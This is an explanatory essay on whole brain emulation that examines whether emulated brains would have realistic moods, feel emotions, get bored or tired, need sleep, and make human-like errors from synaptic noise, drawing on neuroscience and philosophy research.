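The adrenaline from a fright halves in the blood within a few minutes, so an error in simulating one fright soon disappears. Cortisol takes an hour or more to halve, and its level follows a daily cycle that peaks around waking. Sex hormone levels can change over weeks. Mood responds to all of these, and probably to slow changes inside cells. Most antidepressants alter serotonin signalling within hours but take weeks to relieve depression, which suggests that recovery depends on something slower, possibly a change in which genes are active.

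An emulation could lose its daily rhythm of mood by accident. Cells in the hypothalamus keep time with genes whose proteins gradually switch those same genes off, in a cycle of about 24 hours. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, gene activity first appears at level 7, so a level 6 emulation would have no working clock unless its builders added one. The emulation of a man who had always been gloomy in the morning and cheerful by evening might then have the same mood all day.

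Builders could add a simple 24-hour signal, but they would have to decide whether it should follow outside time or the emulation's own time when the emulation runs fast. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation with a clock tied to the outside world would live through almost three years in one cycle, so the body model would have to speed up along with the brain model.

Slow errors are also hard to detect. Suppose that simulated cortisol rises by 1 per cent an hour because the feedback that should restrain it is missing. Nobody would notice in a ten-minute test, but after a week the level would be more than five times what it should be. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that builders could ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation that only has to be faithful for a few days. That shortcut may be harmless in a test of fear, but it may not be in a study of depression, which can last for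 months.

In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, a layman's essay, the science fiction writer Nick Wolven makes a similar point about hunger. He argues that a programmer couldn't add hunger as an app, like the battery gauge on a phone. It depends on blood sugar, temperature, the gut and other things that affect one another over time, and it shows up as irritation or tiredness as well as a wish to eat. He thinks this makes emulation unlikely to work. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that builders need to understand how bodily signals change over hours and days before they can expect realistic moods.

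### What mood a copy would wake in

A brain scanned after death would hold traces of the person's last hours, which may have included illness, fear or sedation. Builders could start the emulation from the scanned chemical state or replace it with values typical of a healthy, rested person. The second choice seems kinder but would depart from the original. If the model reproduced the brain's slow processes accurately, the starting state should matter less over time, as the emulation's circumstances and usual temperament came to shape its mood. Otherwise, the emulation might never return to its usual mood. There is no direct experimental evidence on this yet.

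Sandberg and Bostrom think that a scanned brain attached to a standard spinal cord might need months to adapt, during which the simulated body would be practically paralysed. Nicotra and colleagues list depression, despair, bitterness and grief as the first reactions to a spinal injury, and an emulation that woke up unable to move might react the same way.

Leaving the body out at first would bring other problems. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing a 1966 study, warn that people deprived of sensation or movement appear to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience three days in just over four minutes, so technicians would have to connect its senses before switching it on. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a simulated world might have to be convincing to protect emulated people's long-term mental health,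 because a merely adequate one would probably feel confining.

### Whether an emulation would feel its emotions

Most of the evidence so far concerns functional emotion, a state that affects thought and behaviour as an emotion would. An emulation has functional fear if a threat makes it stop, look for a way out and avoid the place afterwards. A felt emotion is a conscious experience, and philosophers disagree about whether software could have one.

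David Chalmers argued in 1995 that an emulation could feel emotion. If surgeons replaced a terrified man's neurons one by one with chips that responded to every input exactly as the neurons did, his muscles would get the same signals as before, so he would go on trembling and saying that he was terrified. If his experience disappeared, the loss would have to be sudden or gradual. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between terror and nothing. In a gradual loss, he would at some stage feel only slight unease but sincerely insist that he was terrified, even though he was thinking clearly. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that the terror would survive, and that anything with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a brain would have the same experiences, though he does not claim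 that the alternatives are logically impossible.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. The theory identifies consciousness with how a physical system's parts act on one another as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future states than its parts do separately. Φ depends on physical parts such as transistors, not on the program they run. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that conventional computers have very little of this integration, but they allow that a machine whose hardware was connected like a brain might be conscious.

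A supporter of Tononi's theory can therefore agree that the man with chips in his head would still be terrified, if the chips affected one another physically as his neurons had. The disagreement is about replacing the whole network with a program. On Tononi's theory, the program could report terror in the man's own words and feel none, the kind of mismatch Chalmers finds implausible. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

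No experiment can currently settle the question. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure consciousness. Even if they had one for human brains, it might not work for machines.

Chalmers and Tononi can agree about how an accurate emulation would behave while disagreeing about whether it would feel anything. Both can expect it to swerve from a car, take fewer risks when its simulated heart was racing and panic when its simulated blood filled with carbon dioxide. Whether it would feel anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it. Alan Jasanoff, another neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, asks how a virtual consciousness could escape virtual equivalents of suffering. If Chalmers is right, an emulation whose faulty body model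 kept it in a panic would be in real distress.

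## Boredom, mental fatigue and sleep

People get bored with dull work, tired after hard work and sleepy at the end of the day, but computers do not. An emulation that processes information the way the brain does inherits any of these limits that come from that processing. Modellers might leave out limits that come from the upkeep of living tissue, such as the removal of waste, because software has no tissue to maintain.

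Some limits may involve both the condition of the brain's tissue and the brain's response to it. The brain might monitor its tissue and respond with a feeling of tiredness. An emulation could reproduce that response without the tissue, much as some people feel pain in a limb they have lost.

### Four accounts of boredom

A clerk who has to check ten thousand invoices against a list will probably get bored, but researchers have no agreed explanation of why.

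*The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood et al., 2012) defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity" and explains it as a failure of attention. A bored clerk, for example, cannot keep her mind on her invoices or on any satisfying thoughts of her own. She notices that she can't concentrate and blames the invoices for it.

The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson think attention only partly explains boredom. According to their model in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), people get bored if they cannot pay attention to what they are doing or if it serves no goal they value. Attention can fail because a task is too hard or too easy. When Westgate and Wilson gave people a simulated air-traffic-control task, those who found it much too easy or much too hard were the most bored. The clerk might be less bored if she learned that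 the invoices were evidence in a fraud case, even though checking them would be just as monotonous.

In *The Anatomy of Boredom*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou defines boredom by its function, which he thinks is to keep mental engagement within an acceptable range, partly by predicting when it will fall short. He describes boredom as the painful realisation that one's mind is not satisfactorily engaged. *Cognitive homeostasis*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, similarly proposes that boredom signals that a person is making poor use of their mental resources. On Elpidorou's definition, an emulation could be bored if it had a state that regulated mental engagement in this way, whatever its computer was made of. Whether the realisation would be painful is as unsettled as whether an emulation would feel fear.

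Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, start from the fact that some mental processes can do only a few things at once. While a clerk uses her attention and working memory to process invoices, she cannot use them for anything else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative she gives up. *Inattention over time-on-task* explains how this leads to boredom. The longer she works, the less she usually gains by continuing and the more she could gain by switching, so the opportunity cost rises and she feels bored. On this account, she should be more bored when her phone is on the desk than when there is no phone in the building.

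### People who gave themselves electric shocks

Boredom can be unpleasant enough to make people behave strangely, though how strangely is disputed. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) put students in a bare room without phones or pens for 6 to 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students rated their enjoyment at about 5 on a nine-point scale. In a comparison done at home, 15 people who only thought averaged 3.2, while 15 who could read, listen to music or browse the web averaged 6.9.

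In another experiment, Wilson and his colleagues gave 55 students an electric shock, and 42 of them said they would pay to avoid another. The students then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that delivered the same shock. Of the 42, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man gave himself 190 shocks. The researchers concluded that many people would rather do something unpleasant than do nothing.

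Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, objected that 24 of the 42 never pressed the button, and that the group had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant on average. Of the 18 who pressed it, 14 gave curiosity about the shock as a reason and 4 mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 described pleasant thoughts about things like friends and beach holidays.

Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that the students already knew what the shock felt like, and that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards. They asked why anyone enjoying their thoughts would take an unpleasant shock just to see whether it was still unpleasant.

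Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested the explanations against each other. They set the shock for each person at a level that was slightly painful and then raised it by 30 per cent. In their first experiment, 70 people had four buttons, which gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of these people, 62 shocked themselves, and most of the 62 tried every button, whereas someone who only wanted a break from thinking should have chosen the weakest shock. In later experiments in the series, which tested 254 people in all, people still shocked themselves when they were helped to think pleasant thoughts. Eder and colleagues concluded that curiosity was the more likely motive.

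Boredom may still have contributed, since a person with nothing to do has more reason to be curious about a button. In Eder and colleagues' first experiment, people who found the period more boring gave themselves somewhat more shocks (a correlation of 0.31). In 2015, Remco Havermans and colleagues had people watch an 85-second clip of indoor tennis repeatedly for an hour. More than 90 per cent gave themselves shocks, 22 on average.

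Neither motive depends much on tired tissue. The students in the bare room had done no hard work, yet many pressed the button within 15 minutes.

### Why an emulation would get bored

All four accounts explain boredom in terms of attention, goals or the value of other activities, not the upkeep of cells. If any of them is right, boredom comes from how the brain processes information, and a faithful emulation of the clerk would get bored with the invoices too.

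This conclusion rests on psychological theories based mostly on what people do and how they say they feel. Researchers know much less about the circuits involved. The brain probably relies on dopamine and other neuromodulators to judge whether something else would be more rewarding, so an emulation with perfect wiring but poorly modelled chemistry could make that judgement badly. It might check invoices for a week without getting bored, or it might find everything boring, including activities the original person loved.

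Boredom could also be less useful to an emulation than it is to a person. While the clerk spends an hour on invoices, she can't do anything else. Her emulation could check them while another copy of it went to a concert. But the copied brain would still weigh its options as if it had only one body, and the thought of the other copy at the concert might make the invoices even duller.

### Why mental work is tiring

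Boredom can set in within minutes, but mental fatigue often takes hours and can follow work a person enjoys. After four or five hours, professional chess players typically start making mistakes they would not make when rested.

Kurzban and colleagues explain fatigue in the same way as boredom. They describe mental effort as the "conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing, in a passage quoted in *When do we experience effort?*, which rejects their account. On their account, nothing in the brain has run out. According to *Feeling the force*, they use daydreaming as an example of what people give up by continuing a task, because it is rewarding and available at any time. A harder task leaves less room for daydreaming and so has a higher opportunity cost.

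Some evidence fits this account well. Exhausted people often do better when they are offered more money, which suggests they have not lost the ability to do the work. People also judge effort by comparison with the alternative. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* builds on earlier findings that people are more willing to take on a demanding memory task when the alternative is doing nothing than when the alternative is an easier task.

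But Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that the account can be adjusted to fit too many results. Their example is the N-back task, the letter-matching memory test that Linssen and Koene would give to emulations. Some people give up money or even accept pain to avoid its hardest versions. If the task takes up all of a person's attention, comparing letters three places apart should be no more unpleasant than comparing them two places apart, because the person loses the same daydream either way. The account predicts a difference only if people can daydream with whatever attention is left over, and it does not specify how much that is.

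Otto and colleagues also discuss why the brain can do so few demanding things at once. One theory is that different tasks use some of the same neural representations. This helps people apply what they learn in one task to another, but it also makes those tasks interfere with each other when a person attempts them together. An emulation would have the same problem. Running it on a faster computer would get both tasks done sooner but wouldn't make it better at doing them simultaneously.

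### Brain chemistry after a day of hard work

A rival theory holds that demanding mental work changes the chemistry of the brain regions that do it. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account*, tested this on 40 people who did two computer tasks for six and a quarter hours, with a new letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people judged either whether the letter was a vowel or whether it was a capital, depending on its colour. In the other, the N-back task, they had to remember earlier letters. For 24 people, the rule in the first task changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and the N-back task required remembering letters three places back. For the other 16, the rule changed once in every 24 letters, and they had to remember only the previous letter.

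One group did hard versions of the tasks and the other did easy versions, which was a good way to separate fatigue from boredom and the passing of time. Both groups kept getting more than 80 per cent of their answers right and reported similar increases in tiredness. But they differed in the choices they made between tasks. As the day went on, the group with the hard version increasingly preferred a smaller reward they could have soon or with little effort to €50 that meant waiting or working harder. Their pupils also widened less while they were deciding, which suggests that they put less effort into the decision. Their willingness to gamble did not change.

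Three times during the day, the researchers scanned participants with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates how much of a substance a brain region contains. They were particularly interested in glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, which neurons need but which is toxic in large amounts outside cells. By the end of the day, the group with the harder tasks had more glutamate in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control thought and action. Glutamate levels in the visual cortex did not differ between the two groups.

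Glutamate fell in the people who did easy work and did not rise in those who worked hard, although news reports and summaries often describe the result as a build-up. Wiehler and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that everyone began with a high level, perhaps because the scanner and the instructions were new, and that hard work then kept the level from falling. Another measurement fitted their prediction better. Glutamate and a related substance, glutamine, moved more freely in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-working group as the day went on, which could mean that more of them were outside the cells. People with a larger increase in this movement also shifted more towards easy options (a correlation of 0.43).

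Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculated that the extra glutamate could not be outside the cells. The groups' glutamate levels differed by about 10 per cent, or roughly 1 millimole per litre. The space between cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre, compared with a normal level of around 0.003. Neurons die within minutes at about 0.05, so the participants would have suffered brain damage. Möller thinks the scans more likely reflect changes in how cells produce energy, and that the people with easy tasks may have got used to them. He considers it plausible that hard work uses up some resource.

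That resource is unlikely to be the brain's overall energy supply. The review *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reports that solving problems typically raises energy use only slightly or not at all.

Later work has supported the shift in choices better than the chemical explanation. In an experiment described in Scientific American, people who had grown tired of memory tests were much less likely to choose a hard test worth up to $8 over an easy one worth $1. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* found that glutamate, lactate and aspartate in another frontal region helped to predict who would make an effort, but people with middling glutamate levels made the most effort. The study also compared different people, so it does not show how a day's work affects any one person.

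Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, proposes a different chemical cause. Active neurons change the concentrations of potassium, calcium and other ions in the fluid around them, which affects how readily the neurons fire. Long mental work might make it harder for the brain to regulate these concentrations. Monai found no study that had directly tested the idea during ordinary mental work.

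### Whether an emulation would tire

If Kurzban and colleagues are right, an emulation would tire as its original did, because it would weigh the same benefits and drawbacks. If fatigue comes from chemistry, whether the emulation tires depends on how detailed it is. A spiking model at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale contains no glutamate or potassium. It could do memory tasks all day without any chemical building up or running out, and in the evening it might still be willing to wait for the €50.

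Omitting only part of the chemistry could be worse than omitting all of it. Wiehler and colleagues built a simple model in which mental effort adds to a substance and the brain clears away a fixed share of whatever is there. If X is the amount of the substance, then

change in X = a × effort − c × X

where a is how much each unit of effort adds and c is the share cleared in each period. With steady effort, X settles at a × effort ÷ c. This can explain why glutamate fell in people with easy tasks, if they started the day above their settling point. Now suppose that a team building an emulation includes the effect of effort but treats clearance as housekeeping and leaves it out, so that c is zero. X then rises whenever the emulation makes an effort and never falls. The emulation would become more and more tired, and no amount of rest would help.

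Testers could adapt the experiment to check an emulation for fatigue. They would offer it a choice between small rewards for easy work and large rewards for demanding work, in the morning and again after six hours of work. This would be a better test than measuring the emulation's accuracy or asking how tired it felt, because in the experiment even the people doing the hard tasks stayed accurate, and both groups said they were equally tired.

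### Sleep and the strength of synapses

Sleep probably has several functions, and whether an emulation would need to sleep depends on which function is considered. One theory about its main purpose is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003. When people learn during the day, many of their synapses get stronger. Strong synapses need more energy and space, and they make learning harder because a synapse near its maximum strength cannot record much more. Tononi and Cirelli think that deep sleep weakens synapses overall while preserving the important differences between them, so that the brain can learn again the next day.

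In 2017, Luisa de Vivo, Tononi, Cirelli and colleagues measured 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area of contact between the two neurons at a synapse, which is larger in stronger synapses, was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after a period awake. Roughly the largest fifth of the synapses did not shrink.

Other experiments suggest that sleep also strengthens synapses. Guang Yang and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice that slept after learning to run on a rotating rod grew more new connections on certain branches of their neurons than mice kept awake. In young cats with one eye covered, sleep enhances the resulting changes in the visual cortex. Sleep may affect different synapses differently, and critics of the hypothesis doubt that sleep mainly weakens them.

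If Tononi and Cirelli are right, an emulation that learns would need something like sleep. Its synapses could still reach their limits, even though it would not have to save energy or space in a skull. With the mouse figures as a rough guide, contacts that shrink by 18 per cent in sleep must grow by 22 per cent while the animal is awake. Seven days of such growth without sleep would make them four times as large. Real synapses would presumably stop growing well before that, and an emulation that copied them would then have trouble learning.

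Artificial networks can also need something like sleep. In 2020, Yijing Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that a simulated network of spiking neurons became unstable after long periods of learning without supervision. Exposing it to slowly varying noise, which they compared to the brain waves of deep sleep, made it stable again. The network was far simpler than a brain and had no cells to maintain, so this need must have come from the way it learned.

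Builders could avoid the problem by holding the strength of every synapse constant, but the emulation could not then form lasting memories. A copy that runs for only an hour before its employer replaces it with a rested one has little need for sleep anyway.

### Sleep and memory

Many researchers think sleep also helps make memories last. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an influential theory of how the brain avoids a problem that also affects artificial networks, which can overwrite what they already know when they learn something new quickly. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences first and later replays them to the cortex, which learns them gradually alongside older memories.

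When rats sleep after exploring a track, cells in the hippocampus that were active together on the track tend to be active together again, which is called replay. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which most replay occurs, and their rats were slower to learn where to find food.

Researchers are less certain how much of this requires sleep. Replay also happens in awake, resting animals, and people can remember more after sitting quietly for a few minutes. Sleep may help partly because no new experiences interfere with the old ones. The role of dreaming sleep is particularly controversial, because some antidepressants greatly reduce it without causing obvious memory problems.

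Whichever side is right, overwriting is a problem of information processing, so an emulation with a copied hippocampus and cortex would need time for replay. If quiet rest is enough for replay, the emulation might need less sleep than the person it was copied from. An emulation that never rested might do well for a day but remember little of that day a month later.

### Sleep and waste

Waste removal is the best candidate for a function of sleep that an emulation could do without. In 2013, Lulu Xie, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that the space between cells took up 14 per cent of the cortex in awake mice and 23 per cent in sleeping ones. Fluid flowed through this space more easily in the sleeping mice, which cleared beta-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, twice as fast.

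By contrast, a 2024 study led by Nicholas Franks at Imperial College London found that mice cleared about 30 per cent less of a dye from their brains during sleep than while awake. Supporters of the earlier result argue that the 2024 study's methods were unsuitable, and the dispute continues.

The disagreement matters for medicine but little for emulation, because a simulated neuron does not produce beta-amyloid unless someone programs it to. If brains sleep to remove waste, an emulation has one less reason to sleep.

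The same may be true of some of the more serious effects of sleeplessness. Rats die after two or three weeks without sleep. In 2020, Alexandra Vaccaro and colleagues at Harvard found that sleep-deprived fruit flies accumulated harmful oxygen compounds in the gut, and that flies given antioxidants had a normal lifespan even though they hardly slept. An emulation with a simple model of the gut would be safe from this damage, though lack of sleep might still impair its memory.

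### Sleepiness without the need for sleep

An emulation could still get sleepy even if it no longer benefited from sleep. As neurons use energy, adenosine builds up around them and makes people drowsy. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's effects. Adenosine is a by-product of cell upkeep, but the brain's response to it is part of how the brain works. A model that included both adenosine and this response would make the emulation sleepy every night.

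The reverse would be more dangerous. An emulation that lacked adenosine but still learned as a brain does would need sleep but not feel sleepy. It might feel alert while its memory got worse, and its employer would have no warning before it started making mistakes.

How fully an emulation can reproduce sleep also depends on its level of detail. Monai describes experiments in which researchers applied a mixture of ions typical of waking to part of a sleeping mouse's cortex. Activity there became more like that of waking, although the mouse did not wake up. Ion concentrations first appear at level 5, so the builders of a level 4 emulation would need another way to switch it between sleep and waking.

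Parts of a tired brain can sleep while the rest is awake. In 2011, Vladyslav Vyazovskiy, Tononi and colleagues kept rats awake past their usual sleep time and found that small groups of neurons in the cortex briefly stopped firing, as they do in deep sleep. When this happened in the motor cortex just before a rat reached for a sugar pellet, the rat was more likely to miss. An accurate emulation kept awake too long should make the same sort of mistake.

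### Waiting at high speed

Running an emulation faster does not make it more patient. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a one-second wait as nearly 17 minutes, slightly longer than the students spent alone with the shock button.

| Event | Real time | Time for an emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds | 70 seconds |
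| Usual gap before someone replies in conversation | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Short delay on a computer | 1 second | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| Ride in a lift | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Coffee break | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Weekend | 48 hours | 5.5 years |

A single wait of 17 minutes is tolerable, and on average the students in the bare room did not mind theirs much. An emulation that had to wait for a human colleague's answer fifty times a day would be worse off. Whether it got bored would depend on what else it could do. If it had a book, or friends running at the same speed, it could spend the time reading or talking.

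Its owner could also pause it. A paused emulation does no processing, so it cannot be bored, and when it resumes, the reply would seem to have arrived at once. Pausing works well if the software can predict when a wait will start, but less well in a conversation, where the emulation has to listen to a person who takes several seconds to finish a sentence. For that it would need to slow down to near human speed.

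Sleep would also be an obstacle. At a thousand times human speed, the emulation would experience a full day in 86 seconds and sleep for about 29 of them. If it stayed at that speed during a ten-minute telephone call, it would live through almost a week, and the caller would hear about half a minute of silence every minute and a half.

### Boredom in a very long life

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could live through 300 years in about 110 days. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" that anyone who lived long enough would find life unbearably tedious.

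Williams takes his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is 342 years old. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses to take any more of the elixir and dies.

Williams argues that some desires, which he calls categorical, give a person a reason to go on living. Someone who wants to finish a novel or see a child grow up has a reason to avoid dying before then, so he does not think death is good for most people. But he also argues that no set of desires could last for ever, and that anyone who hopes for endless life faces a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to her and matter to a person like her will have happened. If her character keeps changing so that new things can matter, her future may satisfy none of the desires that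 now make her want to live, and it is unclear why she should look forward to it.

John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 paper, "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". He accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. For example, a woman who climbs a mountain just to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But people can enjoy other pleasures, including good food, sex, music and prayer, all their lives without tiring of them if they leave enough time in between. Fischer thinks that a suitable mixture of these could keep an endless life worth living. He adds that such a life could include some boredom, because ordinary lives have dull stretches and are still worth living.

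The kind of boredom Williams describes comes from a person's character and memories, and Elina suffers from it even though her body is in perfect condition. If he is right, a faithful emulation would face the same boredom, even in a simulated body that never aged.

Fischer's reply depends on more of the biology. A good meal is a repeatable pleasure mainly because people get hungry again, so an emulation whose body model left out hunger would lose one defence against boredom. Forgetting probably also helps, since music can sound fresh after ten years partly because the listener no longer remembers every note. Feygin and colleagues expect emulations to have perfect memory, which might make a long life harder to bear.

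Evidence from actual lives is limited. In a 2017 study of nearly 4,000 American adults, Alycia Chin and colleagues found that younger people reported more boredom than older ones, so boredom does not seem to increase steadily with age. But the oldest person on record died at 122, and Elina, the 342-year-old, is fictional. An emulation of a willing volunteer could reach her age in less than four months, and people could then ask it whether it wanted to continue.

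## Human error in a digital brain

Turing (1950) listed things people said a machine would never do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He thought the claim about mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine do something its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working as designed. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples, as scientists do, will sometimes reach a false one even if every part works.

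People who say that machines cannot make mistakes often have arithmetic in mind, and expect that the judge in a Turing test could identify the machine by setting a few sums. Turing replied that a machine built for the test would give some wrong answers on purpose, which an emulation of a person would not have to do. In a sample conversation in his paper, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

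### Exact hardware and wrong sums

Suppose a man works out 17 × 24 in his head. He multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, but by then he remembers the first figure as 320, so he answers 388 instead of 408. A computer running his emulation would calculate the voltages of his neurons and the strengths of his synapses, not 17 × 24 itself. If it did this accurately, the emulated man would lose track of figures as easily as the original. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking model, ten seconds of this would take about ten billion billion calculations, and the man's answer could be wrong even if every one of them was correct. The emulated man could use a calculator, as the original could.

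Whether the slip is an error of functioning depends on whether one means the brain or the computer. If some of the man's synapses failed to pass on a signal at the wrong moment, something in his brain arguably malfunctioned. The emulation's makers deliberately programmed such failures into it, so the computer has worked as designed.

Human errors have several sources, and copying a brain affects them differently.

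| Source of the error | Example | In an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures in neurons and synapses | Reading a smudged 3 as an 8 | Happens about as often, but on different occasions |
| The brain's usual methods of judgement | Guessing too close to a number heard a moment ago | Stays |
| The way memory works | Remembering broken glass that was never there | Stays |
| False beliefs | Misunderstanding a tax rule | Stays until someone corrects it |
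| Tiredness | Lapses near the end of a long shift | Depends on whether the model includes the causes of fatigue |
| Faults in the scan or the program | Forgetting a friend's name because software traced an axon wrongly | New: the original never made this mistake |

### Synapses that fail half the time

*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) reports that at most synapses, about half of the signals that arrive release no neurotransmitter. The average chance of release ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and experiments in living animals put it towards the low end. If ten signals reach a neuron at once, anywhere from none to all ten may get through. When a synapse releases neurotransmitter, the size of the effect also varies.

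Much of this noise cancels out when a neuron adds up many inputs. If ten synapses each release half the time, the number that release is 5, give or take 1.6, or about a third. With a thousand synapses it is 500, give or take 16, or about 3 per cent. Noise should therefore matter most when the evidence is finely balanced, as when a bookkeeper reads a digit that could be a 3 or an 8. Nobody knows how many everyday mistakes noise causes.

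In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues studied how noise affects a whole circuit, using a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice from that state, using different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. With the same random numbers both times, a single extra signal in one neuron still drove the runs apart, though more slowly, which shows that the circuit is chaotic.

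The same circuit could still respond reliably. When Nolte and colleagues fed it signals that other researchers had recorded in a living animal as its whiskers moved, a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. A brain can therefore have chaotic background activity and still respond consistently to sensory input.

An employer who restarted an emulated bookkeeper from a saved state would be repeating this experiment on a larger scale. Two copies given different random numbers would soon have different brain activity and make different slips. If they had the same random numbers and exactly the same input, and the program did its calculations in the same order, they would make the same slips at the same moments. The emulation's owner could therefore replay a slip as often as they liked, which isn't possible with a person.

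### How much noise to copy

Nobody could copy a brain exactly enough to predict all its slips. An emulation could still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, which is to stay within the range of what the original might have done, if errors in the model were smaller than the brain's own noise.

Nolte and colleagues' results suggest that a brain model has some room for error. When they added random noise to the model's neurons, the runs diverged faster than they already did from synaptic noise only if the added noise moved the voltage by more than about a millivolt. A neuron's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts, so a model could be wrong by nearly 1 per cent of that range, in a random direction, without making the circuit much less predictable.

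Builders would also have to include the right amount of noise. Without it, an emulated brain would be more precise, but it might also be sluggish because its neurons could fire less often. *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo* compared two versions of a model neuron that received the same total input, one through reliable synapses and the other through unreliable ones. The average voltage stayed below the firing threshold, so only fluctuations could make the neuron fire, and the version with unreliable synapses fired more.

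Rusakov and colleagues explain that noise helps signals get through when a neuron's threshold is too high and hinders them otherwise. Engineers could therefore remove the noise and lower the thresholds to compensate. That might produce a more reliable brain, but it would be a redesign. A faithful copy would have to keep the original noise and thresholds.

Most of the figures for noise come from rodents, but de Kock and Feldmeyer (2023) conclude in *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* that findings about how synapses work cannot be generalised between rodents and humans. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that, in one type of connection, each human contact has about six sites that can release transmitter, compared with about 1.6 in rats. If each site released independently one time in five, a contact with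 one site would fail 80 per cent of the time and a contact with six would fail 26 per cent. Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025) also describe connections between excitatory neurons in the upper layers of human cortex as substantially reliable in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*.

A human emulation with a rat's synaptic noise might therefore be more erratic than the person. But the human evidence comes from only a few studies of tissue that surgeons removed from patients, and laboratory conditions can make synapses look more reliable than they are. More calcium makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter. De Kock and Feldmeyer note that experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with a calcium concentration of 2 millimoles per litre, while the fluid around a living human brain can have as little as 1.2.

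### Whether randomness could defeat copying

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that the brain's randomness might make a complete emulation impossible. Part of the argument concerns analogue quantities, which vary continuously instead of in steps. For example, the interval between two nerve signals can take any value, but a digital computer has to round it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that noise already blurs every quantity in the brain, so a computer only needs steps smaller than the blur. Shores responds with an "argument for noise", which holds that analogue noise is useful because it lets neurons try an unlimited range of slightly different settings as they learn, and that digital noise may be a poor substitute.

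The other part concerns what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts. In a casino, by contrast, extreme results are rare and each spin of the wheel is independent of the last. Shores cites findings that neural noise is closer to 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, so one disturbance can still affect events much later. Following Mandelbrot, Shores treats such noise as wild and doubts that a program could easily imitate it.

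Turing had already answered a version of the analogue objection. He imagined using a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine of his time, to calculate π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 about 55 per cent of the time, and a judge would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. An emulation likewise only has to match the kinds of mistake the original makes and how often it makes them.

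Programs can imitate wild noise, though it is harder to imitate than a coin toss. They can produce 1/f noise by adding random fluctuations of many speeds, and they can draw numbers from distributions in which extreme values are common. Real neurons also limit how extreme the noise can be, since no neuron can fire ten thousand times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very unlikely that an emulation would need analogue hardware or true randomness. They say it would count against their view if emulations kept failing for no other apparent reason.

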